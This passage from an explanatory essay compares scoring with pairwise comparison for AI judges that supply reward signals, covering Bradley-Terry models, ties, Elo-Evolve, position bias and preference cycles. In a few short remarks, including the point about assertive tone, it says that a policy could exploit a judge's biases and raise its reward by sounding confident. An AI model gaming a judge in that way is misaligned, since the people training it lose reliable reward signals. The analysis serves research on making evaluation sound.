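$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln P(B \succ A)$$

For a tie between items scored 1.0 and 0.2, this gives a loss of 0.77. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, so training on a tie pulls the two scores together. That is useful if the items are equally good. In NetHack, two messages are often identical, and the program labels those as ties without querying the language model.

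In RL-VLM-F, however, a −1 can also mean that the VLM couldn't determine which image is better. This can happen with two images of crumpled cloth even when one is much better than the other. Treating such a pair as equal would train the reward model on a false label, while discarding it only loses a label.

In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared discarding ties with keeping them on four Meta-World tasks. Discarding ties raised the success rate on every task, by between 1.4 and 5.2 percentage points. The largest gain was on sliding a plate into a goal, where the VLM had labeled 36% of the pairs as ties. However, each setting had only four runs, and results varied between runs by more than most of these gains.

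### When to collect the labels

Motif collected its labels once, before the agent started training. The reward model can train any number of agents without further queries, but it can score them only from what it learned in the recorded games. If a new agent gets much deeper into the dungeon than the agent in those games did, some of the messages it sees may be unlike any in the data.

RL-VLM-F keeps adding labels as the policy improves. At first the VLM compares images of a nearly shut drawer, and later it compares images of the drawer at every stage of opening. The drawback is that the reward changes while the policy is learning from it.

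CoRe is somewhere in between. It makes 20 queries every 4,000 steps but stops at 500 labels, which it reaches in about the first quarter of training. RL-VLM-F used 5,000 labels on the same Meta-World tasks. The reward written in code gives CoRe's policy a useful signal before the comparisons have had much effect, so 500 labels might not be enough for a method that uses comparisons alone.

### Learning the policy straight from preferences

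A method can also leave out the reward model. Luu and colleagues replaced the reward of each step with the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the action taken. The total for a segment is then

$$S(\sigma) = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where π is the policy, γ is the discount factor and α sets the scale. The probability that the first segment wins is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{S(\sigma_1)}}{e^{S(\sigma_1)} + e^{\lambda S(\sigma_2)}}$$

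Luu and colleagues can adjust λ, and when it is 1, the formula has the same form as Bradley-Terry. For one-step segments with α also at 1, if the policy gives the preferred action a probability of 0.5 and the other action 0.25, the predicted chance of the correct label is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 67%. Minimising the cross-entropy loss makes the preferred action more likely relative to the other. This is ordinary supervised learning, without any trial and error.

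*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers a possible explanation of how a method can learn to act well in the long run without a reward. If the judge prefers better decisions, as the regret model assumes, then the labels contain information about the *advantage* of an action, which is how it compares with the best action available in that state. The best action has an advantage of 0, and the others have negative advantages. An agent that knows these numbers can pick the action with the highest one, because the advantages already include long-term consequences.

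Luu and colleagues had Gemini make 10,000 comparisons of segments from 2,500 recorded attempts, about half of them successful. Gemini was right about 70% of the time on three tasks and 81% on the fourth. They trained one set of policies directly on these labels and another with RL-VLM-F, which fitted a reward model to the same labels. The direct method succeeded 70.0% of the time on average, compared with 61.7% for RL-VLM-F. With perfectly correct labels, the direct method reached 78.3%. One run on the drawer task took 0.4 hours with the direct method and 1.3 hours with RL-VLM-F.

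Both methods used the same labels, so the difference comes from how each used them. Luu and colleagues suspect that errors in a reward model carry over into the policy and grow. But they acknowledge that RL-VLM-F, which was designed for an arm that keeps making new attempts, may need more tuning of its reward model to work with recordings. A reward model can also score behaviour that nobody has recorded, whereas the direct method learns only from the segments in its data.

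### Using a win as the reward

With language models, a win in a comparison can serve as the reward itself. *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) pairs each response from the policy with another model's response to the same prompt. The language model Qwen3-14B judges the pair, and the reward is 1 if the policy's response wins and 0 if it doesn't.

GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average. If two responses in a group of eight win, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The winners get an advantage of 1.73 and the losers −0.58. Each response needs only one comparison, so the method takes far fewer judgements than comparing every pair in the group. Zhao and colleagues also generate the opponents' responses in advance, which avoids running several large models during training.

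A narrow win and an easy win both count as 1, so the reward contains little information about quality unless the opponent is well chosen. If all eight responses win or all eight lose, their rewards are equal and the group teaches the policy nothing. Zhao and colleagues choose opponents with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The expected chance that the policy beats opponent $M$ is

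$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_M - R_\pi)/400}}$$

where $R_M$ and $R_\pi$ are their ratings. This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. After each comparison, the policy's rating changes in proportion to the result minus $E$, much as the scores of A and B changed above. So although the method gives the policy its wins directly, it still uses hidden scores to decide whom the policy should face.

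The policy starts with a rating of 1350, so it should beat an opponent rated 1400 about 43% of the time and one rated 2000 about 2% of the time. Against the stronger opponent, a group of eight would lose every comparison about 83% of the time. The program therefore mostly selects opponents with similar ratings and moves on to stronger ones as the policy improves.

Zhao and colleagues also guard against the judge's possible bias toward long answers. If the policy's response is more than 300 words longer than the opponent's, its reward is 0 regardless of the verdict. This prevents extreme padding, but a response that is 200 words longer can still benefit from such a bias.

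### What comparisons cannot determine

Even unlimited comparisons don't fully determine the reward. Knox and colleagues proved this for judges who compare sums of rewards. They also identified three situations in which the labels may not be enough to recover a reward that leads to the right behaviour.

If a judge is perfectly consistent, its comparisons don't determine how far apart the scores should be. Suppose A always beats B and B always beats C. Scores of 3, 2.9 and 1 fit these choices, and so do 3, 1.1 and 1. If the policy can either get B for certain or take an even chance of A or C, which has an average score of 2 under both sets, it should take B under the first set and gamble under the second. Occasional mistakes by the judge help, because it makes more of them on close pairs than on distant ones, so their frequency indicates the size of the differences.

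RL-VLM-F uses comparisons of single steps. These contain no information about whether a small reward now is worth more than a larger one later, so the designer has to decide that by setting the discount factor.

The last is an episode whose length can vary. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so scores of 1.0 and 0.2 predict the same choices as 6.0 and 5.2. The same is true of segments if they are equally long, since adding a constant to every step raises both totals by the same amount. The labels therefore fix the reward only up to an added constant. If all episodes have the same length, that constant does no harm because every policy gains equally from it. If the policy can affect when the episode ends, the constant can change which policy is best. Here is an example without discounting, in which the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal:

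| Reward per step | Goal reached in 3 steps | Goal reached in 10 steps | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | −10 | The fast one |
| −1 + 2 = +1 | +3 | +10 | The slow one |

Comparisons of equally long segments can't distinguish these two rewards, but an agent trained on the first learns to reach the goal quickly, while one trained on the second learns to put it off for as long as possible.

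Motif may show a mild version of this effect. A game of NetHack ends when the character dies. The reward is never negative as long as the threshold isn't below zero, so staying alive can only add to the total. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained on this reward alone survived longer and fought more monsters than agents trained on the game score, and they describe this as closer to how people play. The language model's preferences may well explain this behavior, but the choice of zero point also encourages survival.

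Many experiments avoid the problem by giving all episodes the same length. Knox and colleagues also describe solving it for episodes that can end early by letting them continue in a final state where the reward is always 0. If some of the compared segments reach that state, the labels show whether ordinary steps are better or worse than zero.

A direct score has a fixed zero, but it may not be the right one. If a VLM gives each picture a score from 0 to 1 and the episode ends as soon as the drawer is fully open, a robot arm can earn more reward by holding the drawer almost fully open for 100 steps than by opening it all the way. With GRPO and one reward per response, a constant added to every reward cancels out for either kind of feedback.

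## Why a comparison can be less noisy than two scores

A comparison ranks two images but doesn't measure how far apart they are. The main reason to use one anyway is that the judge may rank the images correctly more often than it would by scoring each separately. Whether it does depends on how noisy each kind of answer is.

### The break-even point

Suppose image A has a true quality of 0.6 and image B has 0.5. When a judge scores an image, the score is the true quality plus a random error:

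$$r = q + e$$

The error $e$ follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $s$. If $s$ is 0.1, about two thirds of the scores fall within 0.1 of the true quality.

The scores put B ahead of A when B's error exceeds A's by more than 0.1. If the two errors are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2 + s^2} = \sqrt{2}\,s$. For a quality gap of Δ, the probability of the right order is therefore

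$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. A comparison makes one error about the difference instead of two errors about the images. If that error has a standard deviation of $c$, the probability is Φ(Δ/c). Comparing therefore ranks better only if $c < \sqrt{2}\,s$, a condition that Zhao and colleagues state in their paper on Elo-Evolve.

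| Method | Noise in the difference | Correct order for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two scores, s = 0.1 | 0.141 | 76% |
| Comparison, c = 0.1 | 0.1 | 84% |
| Comparison, c = 0.2 | 0.2 | 69% |

A comparison can thus be up to 41% noisier than a single score and still be less noisy than the difference between two scores. Scoring each image twice and averaging reduces the noise in the difference to 0.1, which matches the better comparison but takes four queries instead of one. Averaging also works only if the judge makes independent errors each time, and a VLM set to always give the same answer repeats the same error.

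### Thurstone's law

The √2 is almost a century old. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), analysed how people compare weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting. One person comparing the same two samples repeatedly doesn't always choose the same one. Thurstone's explanation was that the impression a sample makes varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment. His law uses the frequency of each choice to work out the distance between the samples:

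$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are the qualities of the samples, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much the impressions vary, and $r$ is the correlation between the two errors. $x_{12}$ is sample 1's win rate converted to standard deviations. In the simplest case, where both impressions vary equally and independently, the formula becomes $S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma x_{12}$. If sample 1 wins 76% of the time, $x_{12}$ is 0.71 and the samples are $1.0\sigma$ apart, as in the example above. The Bradley-Terry model is similar but uses a slightly different curve.

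In this simplest case, a comparison is exactly as noisy as two scores. A person who could turn each impression into an exact number would rank the samples just as well by scoring them. Comparing does better only if putting a number on an impression adds error, or if the errors in the two impressions are correlated when the person sees both samples together.

With equal σ, the noise in a comparison is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to σ, which gives the 84% in the table. Thurstone's example of a positive correlation was someone in a generous mood who sees both samples as a little better than usual. He also described contrast, in which a very fine sample makes the other look worse, so the correlation is negative. At −1, the noise would be 2σ and the accuracy 69%. He expected contrast to be slight for complicated things like handwriting and considered it safe to assume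 no correlation. His law therefore allows a comparison to be less noisy than two scores, but gives no general reason to expect it.

### What happened when people did both

Anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether comparisons made this way are at least as accurate as those people make directly. It used Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Each of seven experiments had 100 participants. Some of them, chosen at random, gave numbers, and the rest saw the same questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. The researchers then converted each person's numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

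| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18% |
| Age of a person in a photo | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |

Two more tasks, on advertising taglines and image search results, had no correct answers. In those tasks, people who compared items disagreed with each other slightly less often than people who scored them.

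Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare items by first scoring each one in their heads. Differences in personal scale can't explain the table either, because the conversion used only one person's numbers at a time, and someone who overestimates every distance by 200 miles still puts the cities in the right order. Rounding may be part of the explanation, since a person who writes "500 miles" for two cities creates a tie.

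More accurate answers don't automatically give better estimates, because each comparison contains so little information. Shah and colleagues therefore also analysed how well each method recovers the qualities of $d$ items from $n$ judgements. With scores, each item gets $n/d$ of them, and averaging leaves a mean squared error of

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the noise in one score, called $s$ above. For comparisons, the error is also proportional to $d/n$ times the squared noise once $n$ is large enough. Collecting more judgements or adding more items therefore doesn't change which method is better. What matters is whether the noise in comparisons is low enough relative to the noise in scores.

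The proof can't give a usable threshold for how low the noise in comparisons must be, because its upper and lower limits on their error are at least 400,000-fold apart. Shah and colleagues instead suggest collecting a few scores and a few comparisons on items with known answers and measuring the noise in each.

They also tried both methods on three tasks, estimating the answers from five people at a time. For city distances, comparisons roughly halved the squared error, from 0.330 to 0.168. For spelling mistakes, scores had a slightly lower error, 0.350 against 0.358, but this difference is far smaller than the variation between repetitions. Comparisons gave a better ordering in all three tasks.

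The choice of pairs matters too. A later version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), shows that comparing each item only with its neighbours in a chain is inefficient because errors build up along the chain. Comparing every item with the same reference item is as good as comparing all possible pairs, up to a constant factor. Elo-Evolve similarly compares all responses in a group with the same opponent's response.

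### An offset shared by the whole group

People often argue for comparisons because a judge's scale may drift or differ from another judge's. Comparing two responses to a prompt removes any offset that the judge adds equally to every response's score, but GRPO already cancels that offset by subtracting the group's average. A shared offset is therefore no reason to prefer comparisons in GRPO.

Such offsets can still make a judge look better or worse than it is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across all responses, these scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores that came with the data. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for about 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores.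 Much of the overall agreement was therefore about which prompts tend to get good responses, which doesn't help to choose between responses to the same prompt.

An offset that changes from one response to the next doesn't cancel. For example, a tired person may become stricter halfway through scoring a group. A language model that scores each response in a separate query doesn't tire in this way, but its scores can still depend on irrelevant features of the response. The robot experiments without GRPO have no group average to remove an offset. If a VLM overrates brightly lit images, comparing two equally bright images avoids that error, but comparing a bright image with a dark one may not.

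### A compressed scale

Judges may also use only part of the scale. Suppose a judge squeezes true qualities from 0 to 1 into scores from 0.4 to 0.6. If it makes no other errors, every response is still in the right order. More generally, multiplying the quality by a factor $a$ changes the chance of the right order to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

If two items differ in quality by 0.1 and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of $s = 0.1$, comparing their scores picks the better item 76% of the time. If the scorer compresses quality differences by half ($a = 0.5$) and the noise stays the same, accuracy falls to 64%. If the noise also halves, accuracy stays at 76%. Compression therefore reduces accuracy only when it shrinks quality differences by a larger factor than it shrinks the noise.

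GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes compression that shrinks the noise and the real differences between responses equally. It can't help when the differences shrink but the noise stays large. Landesberg proves more generally that any rescaling that always gives higher numbers to higher scores leaves their order unchanged. When he rescaled the scores of five judges this way, their overall correlation with the references rose by about 23% on average, but they became no better at picking the best response.

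### Scores that tie

Rounding loses information that rescaling can't restore. If a judge gives two responses 85 each, the scores don't show which one it would have preferred. Landesberg measured the effect of this loss by having GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs twice, once by scoring each response and once by comparing the two directly.

He reports the result as *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a judge achieves. If two responses have qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, choosing at random gives 0.7 on average and always choosing the better one gives 0.8. A judge whose choices average 0.75 has a recovery of 50%.

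| | Separate scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when there is no tie | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct when a tie counts as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the gain came from pairs that GPT-5 scored as ties. In 3,662 pairs, it gave equal scores to responses of different reference quality. When it compared the responses directly, it chose a winner in nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. By rough arithmetic, this accounts for about 17 points of the 20-point gain from 60.5% to 80.6%.

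GPT-5's scores must have bunched on a few values to produce so many ties. It used only about 20 different values, but if it had used them equally often and at random, just 5% of pairs would have tied. The ties therefore don't show that a scale from 0 to 100 is too coarse. When Landesberg simulated the effect of rounding alone, recovery fell from 57.6% with unrounded scores to 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. The drop at 20 levels is less than three points, though he treats 20 levels as a serious bottleneck.

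The instructions may have contributed to the difference in ties. The comparison prompt told GPT-5 to choose unless the responses were indistinguishable. The scoring prompt asked for a single whole number with no explanation and didn't discourage repeated scores. A scoring prompt that asked for finer distinctions might have produced fewer ties, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing two responses together.

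Ties also do less damage in training than in selection. Picking one of two tied responses takes a guess, which may favor the worse one. GRPO gives both the same reward, so the policy doesn't learn from the difference between them, but GRPO also doesn't favor the worse one by chance.

Breaking the ties doesn't help much by itself. On 500 prompts, Landesberg had GPT-5 score each response five times and averaged the scores. The share of prompts with a tie for the highest score fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Repeated scoring apparently added little information about which of the tied responses was better.

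### Both responses in one context

Direct comparison did much better on tied pairs than averaging did on its sample, which suggests that having both responses in the same prompt helps GPT-5 notice differences. This is plausible because a judge that reads one summary alone may not notice a missing date, but the omission is easy to spot beside a summary that includes it. Similarly, a VLM that can't estimate how far a drawer is open may still see that it is further open in one picture than in another.

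In the error model, this makes $c$ smaller without changing $s$. Unlike an offset, a narrow range or rounding, it gives comparing an advantage that processing the separate scores cannot reproduce, because the scores never contained the information.

A judge that notices small differences may also react to irrelevant ones. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested language models that judge speech. All of them favoured clips made louder by 6 decibels when comparing, but often showed no such preference when scoring clips separately. When two responses barely differ, a forced choice can be little more than a guess. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini often reversed their choice on repeated comparisons of responses with nearly equal scores.

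A judge can also be given examples to compare against while it scores. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) put five scored examples in the prompt, which show the model what the numbers mean, and averaged the model's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. On all three of its datasets, scoring this way was at least as reliable as comparing. The paper notes that people, by contrast, judge more accurately by comparing, because it avoids inconsistent use of the scale. The result also means that an experiment can make comparisons look better by using a weak scoring method.

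### From two responses to four

GRPO and similar methods work with groups rather than pairs. Landesberg tried to extend his result to picking the best of four responses, using the comparisons he already had for 3,741 prompts. He credited each response for its wins. Recovery was 51.3% with comparisons and 20.7% with scores, and the share of tied pairs fell from 65.1% to 41.2%. The gain was still large but smaller than with two responses. The result is only a rough indication, since hardly any prompt had all six comparisons that four responses require.

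He then ran a stricter test with every comparison in place, and scoring won.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with 4 scores | With all 6 comparisons | With 4 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The full set of comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that determine the price of a query) as scoring did. The last column shows a simulated result in which comparisons had the same token budget as scoring. They still did worse, though by a smaller margin.

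With so few prompts, these differences are uncertain. For both judges, four comparisons did better than six, which is hard to explain except by chance. GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% here but only about 21% in the larger experiments, so the tests must differ in more than the number of responses. The small test does show that the large gain on pairs may not carry over to groups of four, though it doesn't show that scoring is better for those groups.

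Landesberg didn't train any policies. A judge that is better at picking the best response should give a better reward, but learning also depends on how the judge evaluates the other responses in the group and whether the policy learns to exploit the judge's biases.

### A 4.5-fold reduction in noise

Zhao and colleagues directly measured the noise in scoring and comparing, and report that comparing reduced it 4.5-fold. They used 1,086 pieces of creative writing that experts had rated from 1 to 5. Qwen3-14B, the model that also judged their training runs, scored each piece five times and compared pairs whose expert ratings differed by one to four levels.

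They put the noise in a ranking from separate scores at 35.65 and the noise in a comparison at 7.85, for pairs one level apart. These numbers are on the experts' five-level scale, so both are enormous. Putting them into the formula for the right order gives

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{35.65}\right) = 51\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{7.85}\right) = 55\%$$

The 4.5-fold reduction thus amounts to going from guessing to being right only 55% of the time. The 55% comes from 288 pairs, each compared three times. If the three answers for a pair usually agree, it is less than two standard errors above chance.

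Larger differences should be easier to judge, but the results don't follow that pattern all the way:

| Difference in expert rating | Pairs | Noise in comparisons | Correct by comparison | Expected from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 7.85 | 55.1% | 51% |
| 2 | 209 | 5.80 | 63.5% | 52% |
| 3 | 125 | 8.13 | 64.4% | 53% |
| 4 | 53 | 25.53 | 56.2% | 54% |

The last column applies the formula to the reported noise of 35.65. If comparisons had the same noise of 7.85 at every distance, they would be right about 69% of the time for pairs four levels apart, but they were right 56% of the time, only about two points better than expected from the scores. There were only 53 such pairs, so the shortfall may be chance. It may also mean that Qwen3-14B and the experts judged creative writing by different criteria, which would be a bias rather than noise. The advantage of comparing is clearest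 for pairs two and three levels apart, where it is around 11 points.

The figure of 35.65 depends almost entirely on one very small number. Zhao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the model's scores and the experts' ratings. For each extra level in the expert rating, the model's score rose by only 0.028. The scores varied around the line with a standard deviation of 0.707. The noise in the difference between two scores is therefore √2 × 0.707 = 1.0 on the model's own scale. Converting that to the experts' scale means dividing by the slope:

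$$\frac{\sqrt{2} \times 0.707}{0.028} \approx 35.7$$

With a slope of 0.127, still very low, scores and comparisons would have tied for pairs one level apart.

The 0.707 seems to describe averages of five scores, because single scores for the same piece varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.97. Using averages favoured scoring, since a single score would be noisier still. The slope is uncertain. The line explains 0.3% of the variation, which for 1,086 averages puts the slope less than two standard errors above zero. If the true slope were zero, the noise would be infinite, so even a modest error in the slope could greatly change the "4.5-fold" figure.

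Qwen3-14B's scores were spread widely, with 16% of them at 1 and 13% at 5. This conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' explanation that the low slope comes from a compressed scale that loses 97% of the range. If the model had recognised quality but squeezed its scores together, the small differences that remained would have followed the experts' ratings closely, but the scores were almost unrelated to those ratings. More than half of the variation around the line also appears to be steady from one try to the next, so the model consistently rated some pieces higher than the experts' ratings would predict. Scoring each piece more times or stretching the scale wouldn't remove this bias.

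The experiment therefore shows that a judge whose scores are almost useless can still make slightly useful comparisons. We can't infer from it how much comparing would help a judge whose scores are already reasonable.

### The claim about sample size

Zhao and colleagues also argue that learning from comparisons takes far fewer examples. They say the number of examples needed to bring the ranking error down to ε is proportional to 1/ε for comparisons and 1/ε² for scores. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 1% would take 100 comparisons or 10,000 scores.

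They base this claim on general works in learning theory, but the standard results depend on whether the labels contain errors. A learner needs on the order of 1/ε examples when some rule it can learn fits every label perfectly. With noisy labels, the usual guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε², even for yes-or-no answers such as comparisons. Judges make mistakes when they compare, and Zhao and colleagues assume this themselves when they introduce noise in comparisons right after the claim. The claim therefore uses the perfect-label rate for comparisons and the noisy-label rate for scores.

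Shah and colleagues treat both kinds of judgement as noisy and find no such difference. The squared error is inversely proportional to the number of judgements either way, so halving the typical error takes four times as many comparisons or scores. Their result is about estimating the qualities of a fixed set of items, not training a policy, but it shows that using comparisons doesn't by itself make the error fall at a faster rate.

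## Errors that comparisons introduce

A judge that sees two items together can make errors that are rarer or absent when it scores them one at a time.

### The order of the two items

Position bias is the tendency to favour an item because of where it appears. A simple way to describe it is to add a constant to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\text{first item wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2 + b)}}$$

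Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the hidden scores of the first and second items, and $b$ is negative if the judge favours the second. With $b = -1$, the second of two equally good items wins 73% of the time. If one item is better by 3, it wins 88% of the time from the first position and 98% from the second. The bias therefore rarely changes the verdict on a clear pair. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) likewise found that judges mostly changed their verdicts on texts with similar human ratings.

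Researchers usually measure position bias by swapping the order of the two items and checking whether the same one still wins. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this with 1,120 pairs of answers. The two verdicts contradicted each other on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Picking a winner at random each time would give contradictory verdicts on 50% of pairs.

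Newer models can still have a strong position bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in which the summaries were shown for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent pairs and was less one-sided, choosing the second position in 68 and the first in 38.

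Scoring has order effects too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the criteria in a scoring prompt can change which response scores highest.

The effect of position bias on a reward depends on how the program orders each pair. If the order is random, two equally good items each win half the time, so the bias becomes noise. If the program always shows the policy's latest attempt second, a judge that favours the second position rewards the attempt for being recent.

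### Winners of close contests

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how often judges contradict themselves when two answers are about equally good. It used 29 questions from ten categories, including writing, coding and ethics. Each question had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges compared each pair 50 times, in random order, and also scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The *flip rate* is the share of verdicts from the comparisons that differ from the most common one.

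| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the answers' average scores | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Average flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |

Flip rates varied widely between questions. Each judge had eight questions with a flip rate above 20% and at least eight on which it gave the same verdict all 50 times. A rate can exceed 50% because the prompt also allowed a tie. The judges rarely chose a tie, which was the most common verdict in only three of the 58 combinations of judge and question.

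Nearly equal scores don't prove that two answers are equally good, as GPT-5's tied scores showed in Landesberg's experiment. *The Coin Flip Judge?* nevertheless treats it as a paradox that judges choose winners when their scores barely differ. Its scores also weren't very repeatable. A single score varied by about 0.6 points from one try to the next, so by rough arithmetic, scoring each answer once would put the answers in their usual order only 59% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for GPT-4.1-mini. The comparisons were steadier, giving their usual verdict about 86% of the time, but without correct answers to check against, we can't tell whether those verdicts were right.

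The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer in the first position, because its most common verdict was "A" on 21 of the 29 questions. However, GPT-4o-mini had also written answer A, so it may have preferred its own style.

When a comparer guesses between two close responses, the harm depends on how training uses the verdict. A reward model trained on many close pairs averages out most of the guesses. Elo-Evolve uses the win itself as the reward, so each guess affects the policy directly. Suppose all eight responses in a group are as good as the opponent's and four of them win by chance. GRPO gives the winners an advantage of 1 and the losers −1, so the policy learns from chance. If all eight had received the same score instead, their advantages would have been zero and the policy would not have changed.

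### Attractive but irrelevant features

Some wrong verdicts recur every time the comparison is repeated. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a change of style can make a losing answer win. The judges were four open models from 2024, a small and a large one from each of the Llama and Qwen families. They first evaluated pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots. A language model then rewrote the losing answer in a different style, with instructions not to change the facts or correct mistakes, and the judges evaluated the pair again.

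| Change to the losing answer | Preference flips when comparing | Preference flips when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More elaborate | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

These are averages over the four judges. The large models were hardly more resistant than the small ones.

A flip isn't necessarily a mistake, since the new version may be better and MT-Bench has no correct verdicts to check against. A judge with a low flip rate may still be a poor one, since a judge that gave every answer 5 out of 7 would never flip.

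A second experiment addresses both problems. Tripathi and colleagues wrote prompts with three formatting rules each, such as "reply in exactly 3 paragraphs", so that a program could check whether an answer followed them. Judges could usually pick out the answer that followed the rules better, whether they scored or compared the answers, until a language model made the worse answer more assertive. The accuracy of comparisons then fell sharply, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two rules. The accuracy of scores barely changed, so scoring was less affected by the assertive tone and could still distinguish better answers from worse ones.

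One reason is that a tiny difference can decide a comparison. Suppose two answers both deserve a 5, and an assertive tone adds 0.2 to the judge's impression of one of them. On a seven-point scale, both still get a 5, but in a comparison the more assertive answer wins. When both answers followed all the rules, the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons but gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring. Seeing the answers side by side may also draw attention to the difference in tone, since a judge reading one answer alone has nothing to compare it with.

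A reward model can magnify the error further. If the more assertive answer wins 95% of otherwise equal pairs, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the two rewards about 3 apart. It puts the same distance between a good answer and a bad one that loses to it 95% of the time. A policy could therefore raise its reward by learning to sound confident.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward that fits all three choices would need

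$$r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$$

which is impossible because $r_A$ can't be greater than itself. If a reward model trains on one label for each pair, the loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal. Win rates give the same result, since each item wins one of its two comparisons. If A is really the best, the cycle has hidden that.

Random mistakes can cause cycles, but so can a judge that weighs several qualities in a consistent way. Imagine that it ranks three responses on each of three criteria, with 3 as the best, and picks whichever response wins on more criteria:

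| | Accuracy | Detail | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose a model compares responses A, B and C in pairs, each time preferring the one that is better on more of three criteria. A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and detail, and C beats A on detail and tone. If each response instead gets 3 points for ranking first on a criterion, 2 for second and 1 for third, all three tie with 6 points. A cycle can't occur when every response has a single fixed score.

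*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had LLM judges compare responses from three models in pairs. A judge's preferences form a cycle if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability and 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from random answers. Position bias affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles when all three of its verdicts stayed the same after the order of the responses was swapped, so position bias isn't the only cause.

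Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found lower rates of cycles when four judges compared summaries for coherence, from 0.8% of triples for Llama 3.1 70B to 4.1% for Mistral Small 3.1. They warn that these averages are misleading, since between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. For Llama, this is mostly explained by the number of triples per document. Each document had eight summaries and therefore 56 triples, so roughly 36% of documents would have a cycle even if the 0.8% were spread evenly. Mistral's cycles were concentrated, with 30% of the triples for one document forming a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 on long answers to questions, but it leaves out triples classed as untestable, so its rates aren't directly comparable.

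A program can check for cycles without knowing the right answers. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a coefficient from classical statistics:

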